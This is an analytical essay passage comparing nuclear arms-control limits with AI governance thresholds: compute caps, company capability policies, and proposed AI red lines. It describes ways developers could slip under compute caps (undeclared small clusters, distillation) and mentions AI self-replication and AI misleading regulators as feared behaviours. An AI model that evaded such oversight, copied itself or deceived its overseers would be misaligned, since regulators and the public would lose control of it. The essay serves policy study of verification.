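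American analysts knew the yields of tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the shock. But the rock beneath Semipalatinsk is colder and transmits seismic waves more strongly, so a Soviet test there looked bigger than an American test of the same yield. The estimates also had random error, which analysts in the 1980s often put at a factor of two. With that much error, they would usually estimate a test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit as somewhere between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half of these estimates would be above the limit.

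In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty. The treaty was then stuck in the Senate amid arguments about Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* The delay made the arguments harder to settle, because the two governments were to exchange geological data and the yields of past tests on ratification, which would have helped analysts correct their formulas.

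Better evidence weakened the charge. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded in 1988 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. That summer American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk with a cable buried near the bomb, and Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada the same way. The results supported the seismologists who had argued for lower estimates. In 1990 the two governments agreed to regular measurements of this kind and ratified the treaty.

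The limit seems to have held for all those years without being a focal point, without on-site inspection and without full legal force. Soviet tests did not creep up from 150 kilotons to 200 and then 300 through a series of small breaches. The main harm from imprecise measurement was a false or at least exaggerated accusation, which helped to keep the treaty out of force. A limit of zero removes the argument over whether an explosion was 140 kilotons or 160, but observers still have to determine whether an explosion occurred.

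### What "zero" leaves undefined

Dorsey points out that the test ban treaty does not contain the words "zero", "yield" or "threshold". It also does not define a nuclear explosion. India had proposed wording that would also have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material with explosives, but Western diplomats derided it. The nuclear powers chose ambiguity, relying on the short Australian text and on statements about what it meant.

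Literally zero energy release is impossible. Dorsey calculates that eight kilograms of plutonium sitting on a shelf releases more energy in five minutes than a gram of TNT, through radioactive decay alone. American officials therefore draw the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction. They permit subcritical experiments, in which the reaction dies out, but regard hydronuclear tests that sustain the reaction as banned. Even a subcritical experiment releases a little energy from fission, which is partly why Dorsey concludes that a threshold "exists in practice".

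So this line is all-or-none in physics, but satellites cannot show whether an experiment crosses it, because scientists prepare both kinds of experiment underground, at the same sites and with similar equipment. Germany and Sweden wanted the treaty to ban test preparations as well, and Iran wanted the nuclear powers to close their test sites. The nuclear powers opposed both ideas, and the sites in Nevada, at Lop Nur in western China and on the Russian Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya have stayed in use.

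Governments have disagreed before about what counts as a test. During a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961, American scientists went on doing hydronuclear experiments. Cochran and Paine found that at least one of these experiments seems to have helped develop a small battlefield warhead. They also cite Russian sources who said that the Soviet Union had conducted many experiments with yields under 100 kg, but did not say when.

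An allowance would not have made monitoring any easier. The CTBTO runs the test ban's worldwide network of sensors, which can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima yield (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Every allowance in the table is below that, so inspectors relying on the network could not have policed a limit of 1.8 kg, 10 tons or 300 tons any better than they can police zero. Activity at a test site would also have been little use as evidence of a violation, because a government with a right to small tests would have an innocent explanation for almost anything outsiders saw there.

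The Pentagon's 500 tons was the only figure discussed in 1995 that roughly matched what the network can now identify. A supporter of measured limits could favor it for banning only tests that monitors can see, but it would have let the nuclear powers go on testing new designs, and the non-nuclear countries would not have signed. Estimates near the limit would also have been uncertain in the same way as estimates near 150 kilotons.

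### The charges against Russia and China

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. His agency soon said more firmly that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. The United States did not publish its evidence, and Russia denied the charge. In 2020 the State Department also raised concerns about China, citing activity at Lop Nur and a lack of openness. China denied breaking its commitments.

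The United States made a much more specific accusation on 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, when DiNanno said that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details 11 days later. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports his claim that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km away, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur. He thought there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and said the data did not fit a mining blast or an earthquake. He also accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground chamber so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock.

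The Chinese embassy in Washington called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, a Chinese spokesman urged Washington to renew its own commitment not to test.

Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected something at the time Yeaw gave, but described two very small events 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he published are about 60 km apart, though locations for such faint signals may be inaccurate. He said that both events were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could be confident of their cause from this data alone.

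The Semipalatinsk formula is based on much larger tests at another site, but for a magnitude of 2.75 it gives a yield of roughly five tonnes, assuming an ordinary buried explosion. In a 1966 American experiment, decoupling in a salt cavern weakened the signal about seventyfold. If China had achieved the same, the yield could have been nearly 400 tonnes. The tremor could therefore be a natural event, a small chemical or nuclear explosion, or a test large enough to help design a new warhead.

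A breach of a zero limit is hard to excuse only if outsiders can tell that it happened. Outsiders cannot tell whether China breached this one, so those who already distrusted China believed the charge and others did not. On-site inspectors might find radioactive traces, but the test-ban treaty provides for inspections only once it enters into force.

President Trump had ordered a response before his officials published any of this. At the end of October 2025 he told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later he said Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were all testing. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the energy department, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements from the vice-president and the defence secretary did not clarify what he meant. Some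 people thought he meant missiles. The energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions.

If rivals are secretly conducting tests of a few tons, testing "on an equal basis" could mean doing the same. It could also mean a full-scale explosion, which would be far larger than anything the United States has accused China of since 1996. Experts Losey interviewed for *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to follow a full American test and use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China probably has more to learn from new ones.

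The American government has continued to use the alleged Chinese tests to support the order. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that Yeaw argued at a military symposium in Omaha that the alleged tests justified preparing to resume explosive testing. But by late 2026 the United States had not announced a nuclear explosion. On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the agency wanted to get better at detecting the kind of test that China is accused of hiding.

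Since 1998, no country except North Korea has carried out a large nuclear test, which any government would notice. Nobody outside a few governments knows how well the zero limit has held for small tests. The doubt matters militarily if the alleged tests had yields in the hundreds of tons, but its political effect could be greater, because a government that wants to test again could argue that another country broke the rule first.

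### From 100 warheads to none

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows more clearly how zero can help inspectors. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO planned to respond by deploying American missiles in Europe. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel that deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the SS-20 and its older missiles of similar range. Many critics thought he had chosen zero because the Soviet Union was sure to refuse. It would have had to destroy hundreds of missiles to stop a deployment that was still only planned.

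Negotiators repeatedly considered small allowances. In July 1982 Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, sketched a limit of 75 missile launchers each in Europe during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to have none of these missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, with the Soviet warheads staying in Asia and the American ones on American territory.

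Gorbachev gave up the last 100 warheads in July 1987. He presented this as a concession to Asian countries, and Japan and China had objected to being left within range. The United States had also talked of putting its 100 warheads in Alaska, close to the Soviet Far East. Neither Moscow nor Washington had much military use for such a small force.

A limit of zero warheads was much easier for inspectors to verify than a limit of 100. With 100 warheads, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s, and it would have needed bases, trained crews, spare parts, test flights and perhaps a production line to keep them working. If an American satellite had photographed an SS-20 on a road in Siberia, analysts would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted 33 or a thirty-fourth. American intelligence agencies already disagreed about how many spare missiles the Soviet Union kept in storage.

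Under a total ban, a photograph of a single missile was enough to prove a violation. The treaty also banned production and flight tests, which are hard to hide. A government could still conceal a few missiles, but it could not test them or train crews openly, and after some years its generals would not know whether they worked. In August 1987 the Reagan administration dropped some of its most intrusive inspection demands, explaining that a total ban needed less checking. Another reason was its growing unease about letting Soviet inspectors into American defence plants.

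Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited former bases. One permitted missile was still hard to tell from a forbidden one, because the first stage of the long-range SS-25 looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore stayed at the gates of the factory at Votkinsk, where they could X-ray missile canisters as they left.

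### A range of 480 kilometres

The INF Treaty set a limit of zero, but only for ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It allowed shorter- and longer-range ones, as well as missiles of any range on ships and aircraft. Whether a missile was legal depended on its range and what it was launched from, and neither is always visible from outside.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 it identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but put its maximum range at 480 km, 20 km below the treaty's limit. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. If Russia flew the missile only a short way in a test, outsiders would have to estimate its full range from its size and fuel.

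Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the charge in November 2018. He said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for testing weapons meant for ships or aircraft. It had then flown the same missile over a shorter distance from a mobile launcher on the ground. Each test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a ground-launched missile of forbidden range. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a canister said to hold the missile. American officials stayed away, saying that seeing the missile on display would not establish how far it flew.

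NATO governments supported the American finding. Russia made its own complaints, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Inspections might have helped settle these disputes, but they had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

Along with the 9M729, China's missiles were a reason to leave the treaty. China had never joined and had built a large force in the banned range, which Trump cited when he announced his decision to leave. Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were building such missiles while Russia could not. As with New START, one or both governments had lost interest in the bargain, and a disputed violation at the edge of the ban let them argue about who was to blame.

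In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If the missile is essentially the one Russia displayed in January 2019, the stated range of 480 km was false. However, the claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and Russia was free to lengthen the missile's range after 2019.

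## AI limits set by training compute or test results

Satellite photographs could show a Russian missile but not its range, and photographs of a data centre reveal even less about the AI model inside. Lawmakers have therefore mostly based limits on training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts, and an inspector can later check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. AI companies have also promised to act when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Both kinds of limit can fail even if no one gradually exceeds them.

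### Numbers from 10^22 to 10^27

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the most concrete current threshold regime. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use 10^26 FLOP. These laws allow developers to train models above the threshold but, depending on the law, require them to evaluate the model, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents.

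Some researchers propose banning AI training above a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI and finds that four set such a limit. The lowest limit is 10^24 FLOP and the two highest are 10^27, a thousand times more. Every limit is a power of ten, so each has the roundness that Schelling noticed in negotiated numbers, but 10^24 is no more obvious a choice than 10^25.

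### Why one draft treaty starts so low

The lowest figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition against building AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

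Developers had already passed the higher line. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a cap set too high could be disastrous. Setting the cap below the suspected danger level also leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The margin in a warhead limit follows the same idea, except that military planners could estimate how many extra warheads would matter.

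They ask readers to treat their numbers "only as guesses" that need more study. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They defend a numerical cap by citing the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests and arguing that numbers prevent disputes over wording. However, the long dispute over the size of Soviet tests suggests that numerical limits also cause disputes.

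Hobbyists would be unlikely to cross the lower line of 10^22 operations by accident. Sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, could perform that many in about a week, but together they cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same chips would need about two years at full speed to reach 10^24. The draft lets people keep up to sixteen of them without monitoring.

### How a fixed cap loosens

The 150-kiloton limit allowed the same explosion in 1990 as in 1974, but a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models each year as developers improve their algorithms and training data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about threefold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

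If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP can do what once took 10^25 FLOP after about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3). The table repeats this calculation for faster rates of progress. Its last column shows when a run at the draft treaty's monitoring line could match one at its ban line.

| Gain in efficiency each year | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^25 did | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 did |
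|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The table assumes that progress is steady and helps small runs as much as large ones, but both assumptions may be wrong. Scher and colleagues note that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, and a jump of that size could come with little warning.

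In salami tactics, one side takes a series of small steps, and the other side has a chance to object to each. A fixed compute cap could become less effective without any such step, because every developer could comply fully while the permitted models grew more and more capable, leaving inspectors with no breach to report. Similar changes have happened more slowly in arms control. Against a hardened missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance does about as much as multiplying its yield by eight, so better guidance gradually reduced what a cap on yield could achieve.

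A cap might slow the drift a little, since researchers need chips to try out new algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counted how many past innovations would have fitted under various caps and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likewise expects AI to keep improving under a cap, even one below the amount of compute that developers commonly use. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), goes further and calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

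### Getting more from less training

Developers can also widen the gap deliberately, for example by splitting a training run across many small clusters of chips. The run would still exceed the draft treaty's cap, but nobody would have to declare the clusters. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices and could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week at full speed, or about ten weeks if slow connections wasted nine-tenths of their capacity. The draft forbids linking small clusters for this purpose, but inspectors would have to find the links.

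Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He accepts that smaller clusters would make the tracking more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the small model can have comparable abilities while staying below a compute threshold. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Scher and colleagues therefore add a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. They count between 50 and 100 existing models above their main threshold. But 1% of a 10^25 FLOP run is 10^23 FLOP, so much ordinary fine-tuning would still fall within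 the cap.

Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work on each problem for longer. *Beyond Training* finds that the existing thresholds do not count this computation. It is also harder to control, because a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. However, Barnett argues that a model that became dangerous only after an enormous amount of this computation might have to run in large data centres that inspectors were already watching.

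The 3.67% cap on Iran's uranium enrichment would have achieved little without caps on its stockpile and centrifuges. A cap on training compute similarly needs limits on computing clusters, on changes to existing models and perhaps on how people use those models.

### Lowering the number and counting the chips

Defenders of compute limits accept that a fixed number will go out of date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly, using tests of existing models to decide how far to move it. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission change the Act's threshold without passing a new law.

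To keep a 10^24 cap equally strict while efficiency triples each year, negotiators would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. If efficiency rose sixfold a year instead, the cap would be eight times too high after three years. Publishing the schedule would at least spare governments from arguing over each cut.

The draft treaty instead requires a decision to change a threshold. The head of its technical body can change one immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore loosen the limit by refusing to update it, because the old threshold would stay in force and become weaker as algorithms improve.

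Scher and colleagues also want to slow the drift by restricting research into better algorithms. Developers could use only approved techniques in the larger permitted runs, and inspectors would interview researchers and hear from whistleblowers. These restrictions address the main cause of the drift, but the coalition would have to decide which research leads towards superintelligence. Governments face the same difficulty with the ban on germ weapons, which depends on the purpose of a laboratory's work.

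The defenders have a stronger case on verification, because frontier training is harder to hide than a small nuclear test, which needs only a tunnel. Training takes thousands of expensive chips, a few factories make nearly all of them, and most are in large data centres. The draft would give governments 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a site that inspectors can visit.

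Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that no one can inspect or cap computing power. They cite smuggling, including a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They disclose that they used Anthropic's Claude to write most of the section making this argument. Smuggling does weaken any compute limit, but they propose stricter export controls, including on chips already sold. To enforce those, governments would need much of the same tracking that a compute treaty would require.

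The draft allows data centres to keep running existing models, so inspectors who found the chips would still have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training on the same machines. American analysts would have had a similar problem if the Soviet Union had kept a few permitted SS-20 missiles. Barnett notes that if the monitoring failed, states could switch the chips off and let rivals confirm it, but they would then lose the economic benefits of the permitted models.

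### Thresholds of ability

A limit on ability avoids this drift, because a model that can help somebody build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it was trained with little compute. Anthropic adopted such limits in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a capability threshold, the company would add stricter safeguards. It defined the first levels in detail and intentionally left the later ones largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it also committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

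The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, mainly to stop people with modest resources from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first policy.

Anthropic found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a line. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end.

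Jackson, Raman and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 call for assessments of serious risks but largely leave the method undefined. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods, but they find no agreement on what those are. They add that engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI model.

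### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

The system card for Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic published the model's safety tests, describes a survey of 16 people on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Anthropic reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and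 it counted none of the 16 as believing that the model had crossed the line.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found several faults in the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It had seen the questions and summaries of the follow-up. It objected that Anthropic had gone back only to the five people whose answers implied more risk, although METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. One of the five had never directly answered whether the model met the threshold, so it was inaccurate to say that none of the 16 thought it did. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

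The survey's lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The result would still have been none out of 16 if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%. METR also thought the threshold might be in the wrong place. Progress could accelerate dangerously without full automation if AI did all the engineering and experiments while humans only chose the direction of research.

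METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also did not expect the model to be dangerous but called the evidence flimsy and complained that Anthropic was evaluating its own model. METR's review only partly addressed that complaint because Anthropic could veto its publication, though METR says the company removed nothing.

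So Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but if it had been wrong, its method could easily have failed to reveal the error. The company expected later assessments of this kind to become much more ambiguous.

### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its safety policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new one as a set of more flexible responses.

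The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises a public list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and a report on risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. It had issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

The company gave three reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected, American politics had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. On the last point, it cited a RAND study which found that the highest standard of security against theft was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. An executive also told *Time* that it made no sense to commit alone while competitors were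 "blazing ahead".

Of these reasons, only the ambiguity concerns the thresholds themselves. The others would have applied even if Anthropic could have measured every ability perfectly. In arms control, a state accepts a limit because its rivals accept one too, but Anthropic had promised to stop without a matching promise from anyone. It had hoped that other companies and governments would join it by the time keeping the promise became a heavy burden.

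### Selling a "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sorts models by ability. It defines the "Critical" level in cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The 2025 version used the same definition and required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level.

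In early August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the need for stronger controls to the evidence about Astra and a separate incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

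On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations received it first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. In tests without its usual safeguards, Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in attacks.

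The public version can review code for weaknesses, but OpenAI says it will refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may mistakenly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The restrictions therefore burden OpenAI's customers, which is some evidence that they are not merely symbolic.

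### Moving the line or learning more

Some critics think these cases follow a pattern in which a company announces a limit, approaches it, and then argues about definitions or rewrites the rule. The companies reply that they have learned more about the risks and added safeguards as the models improved.

OpenAI kept its definition and declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, although it had an obvious commercial reason to find otherwise. Critics are therefore wrong if they mean that it changed the threshold. The threshold served as a warning and led to real restrictions, but it did little to delay the release. About four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI was releasing the model to customers. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI decided they were good enough while it had an interest in selling Astra.

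The charge fits Anthropic's pledge better. The company did find its thresholds harder to measure than it had expected, and Jackson and colleagues' account of the field supports this. Anthropic also says it applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a line. But uncertainty about where the danger begins is also a reason to stop earlier, which is why Scher and colleagues set their compute cap below existing models. Anthropic gave up the promise that might have made it fall behind its competitors, while keeping precautions that did not carry that risk.

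Outsiders cannot tell much about a company's honesty from a revision alone, since honest and evasive companies would both rewrite their rules as the technology changed. They could tell more if, before training a model, the company fixed the test, the result that would count as crossing the limit and the people who would judge it. METR's advice for the next survey includes more respondents, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1%. A company could follow all of this advice and still release the model, because these policies are voluntary and the company can rewrite them.

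## Could an AI line be as recognisable as "no nuclear explosion"?

A company can change a threshold it set itself. Changing it would be harder if governments and rival companies all had the same few prohibitions in mind and expected each other to object to a breach. Campaigners and scientists have been trying to establish such prohibitions for AI since at least 2024.

### A deadline at the end of 2026

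In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations, more than 200 prominent people published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories included Nobel laureates, former heads of state and several of the best-known AI researchers. They urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call is about 200 words long and doesn't name any specific red lines. The organisers separately suggested some, such as prohibiting AI from having the authority to launch nuclear weapons, passing itself off as human or copying itself without permission. They also listed mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control.

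A smaller group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had already agreed on five more specific lines in Beijing in March 2024. They said no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. No AI should seek undue power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth line was that no AI should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four.

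The two lists overlap, as one would expect if a few acts stood out to people from rival countries. The overlap is weaker evidence than Schelling's puzzles, though, because the scientists could talk to each other and some supported both lists.

Supporters can also point to human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies without a worldwide treaty, and nobody is known to have produced one. But hardly anybody wanted a cloned baby, and no government thought its power depended on producing one first.

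As the deadline approached, governments had not agreed on any list for AI. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement endorsed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, they want United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They did not define the thresholds, and the leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. On 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the secretary-general, wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, a period that ends almost eleven months after the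 campaigners' deadline.

### Neither clear nor uncrossed

Critics object that the campaign's example lines are unclear and have already been crossed. Criminals use AI to imitate the voices of their victims' relatives, and some governments use it to watch their populations. A government that signed a ban on mass surveillance would first have to decide how much surveillance counts as "mass". It might then have to stop something it already does, which is harder than promising not to start.

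Charbel-Raphaël Segerie directs the French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the call. He argued at the call's launch that if nations cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI, they must at least agree on what it must never do. This is a reasonable defence of starting with prohibitions, and it explains why campaigners might leave the wording to diplomats, but it doesn't show that the diplomats will find wording that is both clear and acceptable. Segerie's side has some historical support on the second objection. Governments banned gas after their armies had used it, so a line can be drawn even after it has been crossed.

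AI researchers disagree about red lines too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees were split over whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured measures to make AI development more transparent.

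The interviewers had told them that a red line meant a limit that, if crossed, should bring a big response from developers or governments, so the split was probably not just a misunderstanding of the term. The sample is weak evidence of what share of the field would agree, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people to get their 25 and found ten of those 25 through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also took place before the events of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The study does show that people can agree that a danger is grave without agreeing to set a red line for it.

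Most existing law does not draw the kind of line the Beijing scientists wanted. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of the European Union and 19 other places that have no leading AI developer. The prohibitions they found dealt with what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as with what the system can do. A ban on conduct is easier to write, but they point out that enforcement then has to wait until somebody causes harm. Only 22% of all the provisions they found were in binding law.

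### Five candidate lines

The table compares five of the lines that campaigners, scientists and diplomats have discussed.

| Line | All-or-none? | Could outsiders see a crossing? | Partly crossed already? | How much of the danger does it cover? | Have states endorsed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Yes, though AI advice may shape the decision | Hardly | No known case | One route to catastrophe | United States, China, Britain and France |
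| No weapon that selects and attacks people without human control | Only if "control" is clear | Rarely | Probably | Part of AI's use in war | Many want a treaty; the United States and Russia oppose binding rules |
| No self-replication without authorisation | Yes for the act, less so for the ability | Only if somebody finds the copy | In laboratory tests | One way of losing control | None known |
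| No AI building its successor without humans | Only at the far end of a scale | Not from outside the company | Approached by degrees | Much of the risk of runaway progress | None known |
| No superintelligence | In name only | No agreed test | Few experts would say so | The largest feared danger, but no misuse of weaker AI | None known |

The ban on AI launching nuclear weapons comes closest to being as recognisable as the old nuclear lines, partly because those lines are already prominent. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed its leaders. Accounts differ on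 how automatic it was, but officers in a bunker seem to have kept the final decision.

This line is easy to endorse because few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, keeping to it is little evidence that governments would give up something they wanted. Other countries would also know that a nuclear weapon had gone off, but they could not tell whether a person or a program had decided to use it.

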